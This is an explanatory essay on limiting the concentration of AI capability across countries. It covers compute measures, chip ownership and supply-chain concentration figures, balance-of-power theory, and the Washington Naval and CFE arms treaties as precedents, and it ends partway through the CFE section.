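# Limiting the concentration of AI capability across countries and regions

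## What does it mean to limit one actor's AI capability across borders?

Limits on the concentration of artificial intelligence (AI) capability are treaties, laws or technical controls that restrict how much AI one state or company can build, or how far its systems reach into other countries. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, develop the most capable systems, while people almost everywhere use them. The United States, for example, already restricts which countries may buy the most advanced AI chips. Some proposals would instead have the leading states limit their own AI development. Anyone who drafts such a limit first has to decide what to measure. Capability means what an actor's AI systems can do, which is hard to measure by country.

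### How companies build and run AI systems

An AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which a program uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, a program processes huge quantities of text, images or other data and gradually adjusts the weights until the model does its task well. A company then deploys the model by running it for users, often in many copies at once.

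Both stages need compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply, mostly in large data centres. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and training on one side and serving users on the other, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI.)

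A model's weights are stored as a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A company can keep the file to itself and let customers use the model over a network, or it can publish the file for anyone to download. A model published this way is called an open-weight model.

Much of the discussion is about chips because they are easier to restrict than the other inputs to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sorts the technical inputs into data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are hard to restrict because they are easy to copy, as are trained models. Chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold from a buyer, and few firms can make them. The paper also warns against relying on compute alone, since some specialised systems do impressive things with far less of it than the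 largest models use.

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Researchers more often use the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines it as a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Both units are based on a chip's rated peak speed, but how much useful work it does depends on the task.

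### Four things a limit can target

Suppose a company called Halcyon has its headquarters and engineers in country A. It trains and runs its only model on 200,000 H100-equivalents in country B, and sells the model only in country C, where it has 50 million users. The model scores 80 percent on a respected test of programming skill. How much AI capability is in country B?

AI capability can be measured by inputs, meaning chips or the compute that went into training. By that measure, country B has all of it and the other two countries have none. Someone measuring outputs, the results that models achieve on tests, would probably credit country A, whose engineers built the model that scored 80 percent. One could also argue for B, where the weights are stored, since a test score has no location of its own. The deployment footprint is the presence of a running system in a region, and it is split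 between B, where the machines are, and C, where the users live. Access means who may use the model. Country C has access for now, on terms that Halcyon sets and can withdraw.

| Target | What one counts | Country A (headquarters) | Country B (data centres) | Country C (users) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Chips, by location | 0 | 200,000 H100-equivalents | 0 |
| Outputs | Best score of a model developed there | 80% | None | None |
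| Deployment footprint | Machines that run the model | 0 | All | 0 |
| Deployment footprint | Users | 0 | 0 | 50 million |
| Access | Who may use the model | Halcyon's own staff | Nobody | 50 million customers |

So a limit can be fully enforced and still miss its purpose. If the government of C caps the number of AI chips on its own soil to reduce its dependence on Halcyon, the 50 million users will depend on Halcyon as much as before. If A's rivals win a cap on chips inside A, Halcyon already complies and doesn't have to change anything.

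The invented company resembles real ones. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and its American competitor Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which often build data centres abroad. In its ownership figures, Epoch AI counts rented chips as the cloud company's and doesn't consider which country they are in. That is sensible for a study of ownership, but a treaty that used the figures would also count chips by owner, regardless of who rents them or where they are.

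Each target also has its own weakness. A fixed cap on inputs quickly goes out of date. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, an allowance equal to 10 percent of quarterly sales today would equal 4 percent in a year and 1.6 percent in two. Inputs are also an imperfect guide to outputs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer weights, thanks to careful selection of data. Testing outputs directly avoids that problem, but the tester needs the developer's cooperation, or at least access to the model. A rule about access can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, though such models have tended to trail the best closed ones.

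### Where AI compute is now

The United States is far ahead when AI compute is counted by location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including chips China makes itself. The estimate uses customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, where the parts of a chip are joined into a working unit. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, says the gap was still widening in the first half of 2026, when the American share of new compute reached 78 percent. India's share is 1.6 percent, according to an explainer on chips and electricity published the same month by the Indian news outlet ABP Live.

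China's share of the world's AI compute is much less certain than the American share. 何 reports that China has about 18 percent of chips by number, but many of them are weaker models. An older Epoch AI estimate, based on a list of large computing clusters, gave China 15 percent in May 2025 and the United States about three-quarters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding chips smuggled past US export controls and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in China. As for rented chips, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses compute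 unless providers have to identify their customers.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. These figures count chips by owner, and the owners have data centres on several continents. The 72 percent above counts chips by the country they are in, so its similarity to the 71 percent is a coincidence.

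Users are a third group. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. The total is about 6 million, roughly a third of the world's stock. Epoch AI has therefore suggested that most AI compute probably goes elsewhere, though the top laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years. For now, a limit on the leading developers would not cover most of the world's AI chips.

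### Concentration along the supply chain

Chips have a long supply chain behind them, and Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each layer of it was in July 2026. The measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. One squares each participant's share of a market, adds the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

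On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of market shares, a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Where a source groups small participants together, Akimitsu leaves their squares out of the sum, so each result is a lower bound. Each figure is also labeled as a direct measurement, a calculation from measured parts, a model estimate or a stand-in for something nobody has measured.

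| Layer | Leading share | Index | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | Firms |
| Cloud services | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | Firms |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | Firms |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | Firms |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 | Firms |
| Lithography for leading-edge chips | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 | Firms |
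| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 | Countries |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | Countries |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 | Countries |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | Countries |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises upstream, from the finished model towards the raw material. That seems broadly right, although the rise isn't steady (cobalt refining scores below packaging) and the figures at the top of the table are the least reliable. Data on model use come from a single platform, OpenRouter, through which developers send requests to many companies' models. Cloud revenue is a proxy for compute. Electricity has no index because the obstacle there is a wait of about five years to connect a new American power plant to the grid.

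A more serious difficulty is that the units in the last column differ. The downstream layers count firms and the mineral layers count countries, so part of the rise comes from the change of unit. Akimitsu shows how much this matters for models. The index is about 490 by developer, but by the developer's country it rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, though the last value rests on only 23 models. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones 68, and those two shares alone give an index of about 4,000. For compute, squaring and adding Epoch AI's country shares of 72 and 10 percent gives about 5,300, more than three times the figure for cloud firms. Counted by country, the index still rises towards the upstream end, but from a level that is already high.

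Which country leads also depends on the measure. China released more frontier models than the United States in 2025, and Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, though that platform may not be typical. But the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. A negotiator for either country could therefore cite figures to argue that the other is dominant.

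Upstream concentration matters for limits because it is a source of leverage, which Akimitsu attributes to the danger of losing an input altogether rather than paying more for it. Without the input, there is no chip at any price. A 1 percent rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by 1 percent times the input's share of that cost, so if gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add only about a thousandth. China put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024.

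This leverage may not last. For every mineral with reported reserves, the reserves are less concentrated than the refining, so other countries could build refineries if they chose to pay for them. Leverage also runs in the other direction, as Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in semiconductor supply.

### Whom a limit holds back

A restraining limit holds back the leading actor, while a lead-preserving limit holds back everyone else so that the leader stays ahead. People often discuss the two together as "AI arms control" or "compute governance", and both can use the same instruments, such as customs checks on chips. But they require cooperation from different parties. A restraining limit needs the leader's consent, or someone strong enough to impose the limit without it. A lead-preserving limit doesn't need consent from the states it holds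 back, but it does need suppliers and middlemen to refuse profitable sales to them.

Some limits both restrain the leading country and preserve its lead. If all states agreed to add no more AI chips, the leader would have to stop growing, but it would also keep its advantage of about seven to one over China for as long as the freeze lasted. It is therefore not obvious whether China should welcome such an offer.

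Limits on companies also have different effects from limits on states. Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute, so it would break a rule that no company may own more than 10 percent, while all Chinese companies together would be well below that limit. Google could comply by splitting into three equal firms with a little over 8 percent each, which would leave the American share of world compute unchanged. A rule that no country may host more than half of the world's compute would constrain the United States but leave Google intact if it moved enough machines abroad. People who fear a dominant company and people who fear a dominant state can easily support each other's limits by mistake.

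### Two tests for a limit

A limit is stable if the actors bound by it prefer keeping it to breaking it. It is enforceable if others can detect a breach and respond to it. A cap set far above what anyone plans to build is stable without inspections, but it has no effect until someone's plans change.

Usually the tests interact. Suppose that a breach would bring a party a gain g, that others would notice it with probability p, and that their response would cost the party c. If it cares only about these quantities, it will keep the limit when

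g < p × c

If an actor gains 10 by breaching the limit and faces a penalty of 40 when caught, the others need to catch more than one breach in four to deter it. Better detection or a harsher response can therefore sustain a limit that would otherwise fail, while anything that raises the value of being ahead in AI makes the limit harder to sustain.

A lead-preserving limit depends almost entirely on detection and response, because the states it holds back never agreed to it and have a large gain from evading it (g) from the start. Suppliers that lose sales also have a g. A restraining limit depends on the leader's own g, and its penalty (c) is hard to impose because the leader, who would bear it, is also the party best able to resist it.

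## What does balance-of-power theory say about a leading AI power?

A country far ahead in AI has no obvious reason to accept a limit, but it might have one if it expected other states to unite against it. Balance-of-power theory predicts that when one state becomes much stronger than the rest, the others will build up their own strength or form alliances until they can check it. The theory is among the oldest in the study of international relations, and political scientists have spent decades testing it against history.

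### Why states check a leading power

Hans Morgenthau set out an influential version of the theory in *Politics Among Nations* (1948). He thought states struggle for power because people do. According to Waltz's *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Morgenthau traced conflict partly to people's desire for scarce goods but leaned towards blaming innate evil. When every state wants power, each gets in the way of the others, and a rough balance results.

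Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) explains the balance of power without relying on human nature. It assumes that states want at least to survive and at most to rule everyone else, and that each has to look after itself because no world government protects it. A state much stronger than its neighbours may have no plans to attack them, but they can't be sure that its next government will be as friendly, and by then it may be too late to resist. Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) quotes Waltz's summary: "In international politics, success leads to failure." Schweller thinks that states often join the stronger side instead of resisting it, hoping to share its gains, which political scientists call bandwagoning.

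Defense Priorities, an American think tank, defines internal balancing as a state building up its own capabilities and external balancing as states forming alliances. In AI, a state balances internally by designing its own chips and training its own models, and externally by pooling computing power with other states or joining them in withholding something the leader needs. Building up at home can take many years but doesn't depend on other states' promises, while an alliance may form faster if its members trust one another. Waltz expected a world with two dominant powers to rely mostly on internal balancing, because no third state would be strong enough to make much difference as an ally.

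Stephen Walt concluded in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, not power alone. How threatening a state is depends on its total power, how near it is, how well its forces can attack and how aggressive it seems. During the Cold War, Britain, West Germany and Japan sided with the United States, although it was richer than the Soviet Union and had stronger allies. The Soviet Union kept a large army in the middle of Europe, so Western Europeans feared it more than they feared the distant United States. On Walt's account, a country could lead in AI by a wide margin without provoking an opposing alliance, as long as others didn't expect it to use the lead against them.

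### How often balancing has worked

Most of the early evidence came from Europe, where the theory does fairly well. No state in modern Europe has kept control of the whole continent. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) studied eight cases from ancient and non-European state systems, spanning more than 2,000 years in all. They found no general tendency for power to even out when one state pulled ahead. The case studies, published in *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), include both successful and failed balancing.

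Balancing clearly failed in ancient China, where seven large states competed for more than two centuries until one of them, Qin, conquered the last of the others in 221 BC. Its rivals formed alliances, but Qin kept breaking them up by making separate deals with members.

Balancing is difficult partly because each state would rather let others do it. In a hypothetical case, three states would each gain $10 billion if someone checked the leader, and checking it would cost $12 billion in total. The three would gain $30 billion together, but none will act alone because it would pay $12 billion to gain $10 billion. If they split the cost equally, each pays $4 billion, and each can hope to save that money by leaving the work to the other two. A leader can make this worse by offering one of the three a favourable trade deal.

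Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the balance of power and summarised his conclusions in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*. He thinks the evidence rules out the stronger versions of the theory. A weak version might still be defensible if it includes Waltz's account of the pressures on states but not his prediction of the result. States would then feel pressure to check a leader but might fail, as Qin's rivals did.

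Eight cases are enough to refute the claim that power always evens out, but too few to estimate how likely states are to check a leader today. The ancient kingdoms also had no nuclear weapons. A state that can destroy an invader's cities may feel less need to match the invader's AI, unless it thinks that AI could disable its own nuclear weapons.

### Armies and navies

After the Cold War, the United States was stronger relative to other states than any country had been before, yet no alliance of great powers formed against it. Many scholars consider this a puzzle for balance-of-power theory. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, disagree because they think the theory applies to Europe, and perhaps to other continents where states share land borders, but not to powers that dominate the sea.

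"Balancing on Land and at Sea" (Levy and Thompson, 2010) compares the alliances of the last five centuries in Europe, where armies mattered most, with those in the wider world, where navies did. It tests whether great powers formed more and larger coalitions against the leader as it became more dominant. In Europe, they often united against a state that threatened to dominate the continent. They united against the leading sea power much less often, and these coalitions were fewer and smaller when power was more concentrated. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it.

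The explanation is that armies threaten other states more than navies do. An army can cross a border, seize land and depose a government, while a navy is much less able to do so. Levy and Thompson argue that the states with the best navies (the Netherlands in the seventeenth century, then Britain, then the United States) mostly wanted access to markets. Other countries might resent the terms of trade, but they feared invasion far more. They could also gain from the leading sea power, such as by getting its help against a dangerous neighbour or a share in the trade it protected.

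The pattern has exceptions and limits. In *The Balance of Sea Power in the Early Modern Era (1648–1713)*, Janžekovič (2024) shows that governments of the period counted one another's warships and guns and wrote the balance of sea power into their alliance treaties. England and the Dutch Republic fought three wars at sea, then joined forces against France. That fits Levy and Thompson's view that sea powers threaten each other more than they threaten land powers. These efforts did not preserve a balance, and by 1713 England was the leading naval power in the Atlantic and the Mediterranean. In 1800, one of Napoleon's pamphleteers was still urging Europe to unite against England.

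Sea powers are not always peaceful either. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) found that countries investing disproportionately in sea power are more likely to start disputes. They suggest that navies let leaders intervene in distant places where their country has little at stake.

The comparison is also mainly about how great powers treat each other. Britain posed little danger to Russia's independence, but it conquered most of India. Levy and Thompson allow for this by saying that sea powers generally respected the sovereignty of "other leading powers in more developed areas". The finding gives little reassurance to a smaller country that depends on foreign AI, because the absence of a coalition doesn't show that the leader was harmless to everyone.

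### Is an AI leader more like a land power or a sea power?

Levy and Thompson wrote about armies and navies, so applying their work to AI is an inference. They also cautioned in an earlier paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), that the patterns in Europe and at sea probably don't generalise to other systems.

One argument for treating an AI leader as a sea power is that its reach grows through trade. American companies gained users abroad by selling services that people wanted, much as Dutch and British merchants did with their goods. The companies need open markets but don't need to govern anyone. Other countries benefit from the products and may want to be on good terms with the supplier. If this comparison is right, most states will go along with an AI leader, and some will compete for its favour. The main exception would be a second AI power, since sea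 powers did balance against each other.

On the other hand, Europeans feared armies because they could overthrow governments, and AI might one day help do that without an army crossing a border. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay written for the Council on Foreign Relations after early 2026, Segal warns that companies with superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in every field) could launch cyberattacks, influence politics or design new weapons to seize power. He adds that AI companies could already cut weaker states off from computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation. A customer state that fears this has a reason to balance, even though no army threatens it.

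Today's AI leader seems closer to a sea power, but it could change more quickly than one could. Britain would have needed years to turn its navy into an army able to occupy France. A model that finds faults in a customer's software can look for faults in a foreign ministry's network the same afternoon. Other governments therefore have to judge the leader's intentions as well as its current actions, which makes Walt's theory more useful here than Waltz's.

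A leader's policies can also change how others see it. Paine (2025), in *By Land or by Sea*, argues that the United States can win a second cold war with the methods of a maritime power, which grows rich from trade. She thinks it is likely to fail if it erects barriers, threatens its neighbours and undermines global institutions, as continental powers do. Export controls on AI chips are also barriers, so if her argument extends to them, limits meant to preserve a lead may slow the leader's rivals while giving other countries a reason to side with those rivals.

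### Two AI powers and everyone else

Segal describes the AI world as bipolar, with the United States and China dominant. He reports that the United States had 40 notable models in 2024, China 15 and Europe three. Countries such as India, Japan and South Korea hope to gain an advantage in some part of the industry, but he doubts that many can become independent of the two leaders.

RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important as What* (2025) similarly concludes that AI competition takes place among countries that already differ in power. Advanced AI requires huge investment and many skilled people, so smaller countries have little chance of using it to leap ahead. RAND allows that a small state such as Taiwan could still matter a great deal because of its place in the supply chain.

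With two dominant powers, Waltz's theory predicts that each will mostly build up its own strength. RAND observed roughly this in early 2025, when competing governments all seemed to be counting on AI to improve their position. China had been investing in it for years. This kind of balancing leads both countries to build as fast as they can, without limiting either, and whether they end up equal depends on how fast each one builds.

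An attempt to control AI at home could have the same effect. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), another RAND publication, describes four scenarios discussed with technologists, policymakers and scholars. In one, fear of a catastrophe leads the US government to take over AI development, perhaps with close allies such as Britain. Other governments may then start their own programmes for fear of falling behind. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, but it fits Waltz's argument well because the other governments respond to what the United States could do with its concentrated power and ignore why it acted.

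The theory treats each state as a single actor, an assumption that fits AI poorly. Segal notes that private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government spent about $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year. The companies also understand the technology better than the officials who might regulate it. In late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and declared the company a supply chain risk while US forces were still using its model. Segal thinks the Chinese Communist Party has firmer control over its companies. If so, the Chinese government could more easily promise that its companies would respect a limit, while the US government might first have to persuade American companies to accept it.

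### Do rivals have time to balance?

Balance-of-power theory gives no timetable. That matters little if rivals have decades to catch up, but it could matter a great deal in AI. Suppose the leader has k times as much computing power as its rival, and that the leader's total grows l times a year and the rival's r times. If r is greater than l, the rival draws level after

t = ln(k) ÷ ln(r ÷ l) years

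The United States has seven times as much AI compute as China. If the US total grew by a factor of 2.5 each year and China's by a factor of 3.5, China would catch up in 5.8 years. To catch up in three years, China would have to grow its total by a factor of 4.8 each year. These growth rates are only illustrations, and a rival could also catch up by copying methods or finding better ones.

Whether 5.8 years is soon enough depends on how fast AI improves. Segal reports that many leaders of the top AI companies expect AI to keep improving predictably with more data and computing power. If they are right, he writes, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years, before the rival in the example catches up. RAND's commentary suggested that human-level AI might be decades away or longer, which would leave plenty of time to catch up. People who disagree about whether balancing will work in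 AI may therefore agree about how states behave and disagree only about how fast AI will improve.

The formula also assumes constant growth rates, but these may change if AI systems become good at developing better AI systems. The leader would then grow faster because it is ahead, and if r never exceeds l, the rival never catches up. Segal expects middle powers to be left behind permanently in that case. He doesn't make the same prediction about China, but the reasoning would apply to any rival that started too far back. States might still want to balance, as the theory says, but they would fail.

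Even if every other country pooled its AI chips, the alliance would trail the United States by about 2.6 to one, because the rest of the world has 28 percent of the AI compute added since 2022. The alliance would also have to include both China and America's allies. It could do more by withholding things the leader can't replace quickly, such as Dutch lithography machines or Taiwanese chip packaging. That could work faster than building data centres, although the countries that control these supplies are mostly friendly to the United States. A rival that expected to run out of time might also consider attacking before the leader got further ahead.

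### Why would a leader agree to a limit?

States can balance against a leader without its consent, but an agreed limit requires the leader to sign and keep complying. So even if the theory is right that states balance, it doesn't follow that they could negotiate a limit. The theory can support the case for a negotiated limit only if the leader expects balancing to hurt it and thinks a limit would prevent some of the harm.

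Let v be the value of what the leader gives up under the limit, and let h be the harm that a hostile coalition would do to it. If the limit lowers the chance of such a coalition from q to q′, accepting it is worthwhile when

v < (q − q′) × h

For example, if a coalition would do the leader 50 units of harm and a limit lowers the chance of one from 40 to 10 percent, the leader should be willing to give up as much as 15 units, which could allow a substantial limit. But if the leader resembles a sea power, the chance might already be only 10 percent. Lowering it to 5 percent would be worth 2.5 units, and the leader would refuse nearly everything its rivals wanted. If Levy and Thompson's finding carries over to AI, the prospects for a limit are even worse, because a more dominant leader would face fewer coalitions and so have less reason to agree.

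Americans disagree about how large q is for their own country. Defense Priorities calls the two camps primacists and restrainers. Primacists believe global dominance is desirable and stable, so they would see little point in giving any of it up. Restrainers think seeking dominance leads a country to overextend itself and provokes others to balance against it. A restrainer could accept a limit on American AI out of self-interest, without caring about fairness to China.

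Even a leader worried about balancing might prefer informal restraint to a treaty. It could keep selling to other countries and avoid threatening them, which might reassure them enough to prevent a coalition. This would be less burdensome than a treaty and easier to reverse, though other states might not trust it for that reason. In Waltz's theory, states are also reluctant to depend on one another, and a treaty would make the leader depend on its rivals to comply. If they secretly built up while the leader held back, it could lose its lead and the benefit it sought by giving up part of that lead.

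Speed further weakens the case for consent, because a leader that expects to be far ahead before others can form a coalition against it has little to fear from one. It may have other reasons to hold back, such as the danger of losing control of its own systems, but those don't come from balance-of-power theory.

If states balance against threats, as Walt argued, the leader could look for limits that lower q a lot while keeping v small. Halving its computing power would be a large sacrifice and might not reassure a small country, which would still have far less. A promise not to cut off foreign customers, or not to use AI to interfere in other countries' politics, could be a smaller sacrifice and address those countries' fears more directly. China might be harder to satisfy. It has its own AI companies and worries about the military uses of American AI, so it would probably care more about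 the size of the lead.

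## How did earlier limits on ratios and regions of arms work out?

A leading power may accept a limit that does it little harm and gives its rivals something they value. The United States accepted such a limit in a 1922 treaty, giving up the chance to build the world's largest navy. In a 1990 treaty, the Soviet Union agreed to cut its tank force, the largest in Europe, though its power was already declining. Each treaty limited how many weapons a state could have and where it could put them, and each lasted roughly fifteen years before a major party left.

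### The Washington Naval Treaty

Britain, Japan and the United States all had large battleship programmes after the First World War, but Britain and Japan could barely pay for theirs. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7 percent in 1921, and its leaders feared that American shipyards would outbuild Britain's, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Japan was spending nearly half of its national revenue on its navy, while the United States spent less than a tenth, according to Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922). The United States could most easily have kept building, so a freeze would restrain it most.

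The three countries met France and Italy in Washington and agreed to limit their capital ships. These were mainly battleships, but the treaty's definition for future ships covered any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns wider than 8 inches. The totals below come from the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), from Foreign Relations of the United States. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and each total equals a whole number of ships of that size.

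| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Ships of the largest size | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 15 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 9 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 5 | 60,000 |

The treaty stopped the United States from outbuilding Britain, but it also preserved the American lead over Japan by limiting Japan to three-fifths of the American total.

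The treaty listed by name the 70 ships that the five powers could keep. With a few exceptions, none of them could start a new capital ship until November 1931, and after that they could replace a ship only once it was 20 years old. They also promised not to transfer warships to foreign navies or build oversized ones for foreign customers, which closed an obvious way around the limits. The treaty had no inspectors, but governments told one another when they began a replacement ship and how large it would be, and a battleship was hard to hide during the years it took to build.

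### Why the ratio needed the regional clause

Japan's naval experts wanted 70 percent of the American total. That would have been 367,500 tons, which exceeded what Japan got by the tonnage of only one and a half of the largest battleships. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, the Americans insisted on 60 percent because the US Navy had made a similar assessment of what Japan needed.

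Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a 1936 meeting at which an American official read out minutes of the original negotiations. Admiral Kato, Japan's chief delegate, had told the Americans and the British that he didn't know how to justify 60 percent to his own people, and that news of American fortifications in the Pacific always caused alarm in Japan. He said it would help him if the United States agreed not to strengthen its bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and that Japan would in return not fortify several of its own islands.

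Kato got most of this in Article XIX. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in listed parts of the Pacific, or enlarge the repair yards already there. The list included Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and Formosa (now Taiwan), but not Hawaii. Britain's part of the list began at 110 degrees east, which left out Singapore, a little to the west, and Britain later built a large base there.

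The clause mattered because a fleet loses strength far from its dockyards. Ships have to go home for repairs, and others have to guard their supplies. Suppose that the United States could keep only a fraction f of its capital ships fighting near Japan. It would match the whole Japanese fleet there when

f × 525,000 = 315,000

or f = 0.6. If only half of the American ships could fight near Japan, Japan would be stronger in its own waters despite the treaty. A fortified base at Guam might raise f to 0.8, which would put 420,000 tons against Japan's 315,000. These fractions are illustrations, but they show why Kato could accept a lower ratio if the Americans stayed out of nearby bases.

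The freeze on fortifications also depended on the limits on ships, because the United States would have been foolish to leave its islands weak while Japan built as many ships as it liked. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, first proposed a clause that would let either country cancel the whole naval agreement and build freely if the other fortified its Pacific islands. He later accepted Kato's freeze, but only as part of a wider settlement in which Japan also accepted the American naval proposal.

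Hughes may have given up very little. The National Interest notes that he expected Congress to refuse peacetime funding for bases at Guam and in the Philippines, and argues that the trade gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. At the 1936 meeting, an American admiral pointed out that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them. In the earlier terms for a leader's decision, v was small for the United States and the reassurance to Japan was large.

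Britain suggested in 1936 that the parties renew only Article XIX. The Americans decided against it because Japan had already walked out of the naval talks. Pell records that Norman Davis, who led the meeting, called the clause "merely a link in a chain" that Japan had broken in several places.

### Where the competition went

The Washington treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. A ship of exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns was just too small to count as a capital ship, and the navies built dozens at or near that size. Some of those ships would probably have been smaller without the treaty, because navies also treated the limit as a target. The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva in the summer of 1927 to cap cruisers but failed to agree. They agreed on a cap in London in 1930, eight years after the Washington treaty. The London treaty, whose text is on the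 naval history site NavWeaps, also extended the pause in replacing capital ships through 1936.

The treaty also capped aircraft carriers, with Japan's limit again set at 60 percent of the American and British limits. But the navies had few carriers in 1922. According to a history by the U.S. Navy, they had used most of their battleship allowances but little of their carrier allowances. The treaty therefore froze battleship fleets while leaving room to build carriers, which would soon matter more. In December 1941, aircraft from Japanese carriers attacked the American battleships at Pearl Harbor.

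Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the close of 1936. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted to abolish the ratio system. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none would. Japan said it had no intention of expanding its navy, but in 1937 it began building the Yamato class, the most powerful battleships in the world when they entered service.

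Japan broke no rule by leaving the Washington Naval Treaty. U.S. Secretary of State Cordell Hull accepted in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. A State Department telegram from the same month instead identified Japan's violation of the Nine-Power Treaty as the illegal act. That treaty, also signed in Washington in 1922, committed its parties to respect China's independence, and Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931.

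The political bargain had failed before the naval one. Davis complained in 1936 that the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific for a pledge of political stability and had got "extreme political instability" instead. The bargain may have been weak from the start. Hattori, a historian of the conference, asks how far the three main powers ever agreed, and especially whether Washington had accepted Japan's claim to special interests in Manchuria. The Japanese politicians who wanted restraint had also lost control. Takahashi Korekiyo had welcomed the treaty as prime minister and later resisted naval spending as finance minister. Rebellious soldiers murdered him in February 1936.

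### The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe

During the Cold War, NATO feared that the Soviet Union and its allies in the Warsaw Pact would use their advantage in tanks to overrun Western Europe. In November 1990, the 22 members of the two alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which was meant to make a surprise attack impossible. It covered five kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, has published the treaty text and a history that lists what each state declared at signature.

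| Weapon | Both groups | Each group | Any one state | One state's maximum share | Soviet declaration, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 40,000 | 20,000 | 13,300 | 33% | 20,694 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 60,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 33% | 29,348 |
| Artillery | 40,000 | 20,000 | 13,700 | 34% | 13,828 |
| Combat aircraft | 13,600 | 6,800 | 5,150 | 38% | 6,445 |
| Attack helicopters | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 38% | 1,330 |

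The "sufficiency rule" limits how much any one state can hold. For tanks, the limit is 13,300 out of 40,000, or 33.25 percent. The drafters aimed for about a third in every category, although the limits for aircraft and helicopters are closer to three-eighths.

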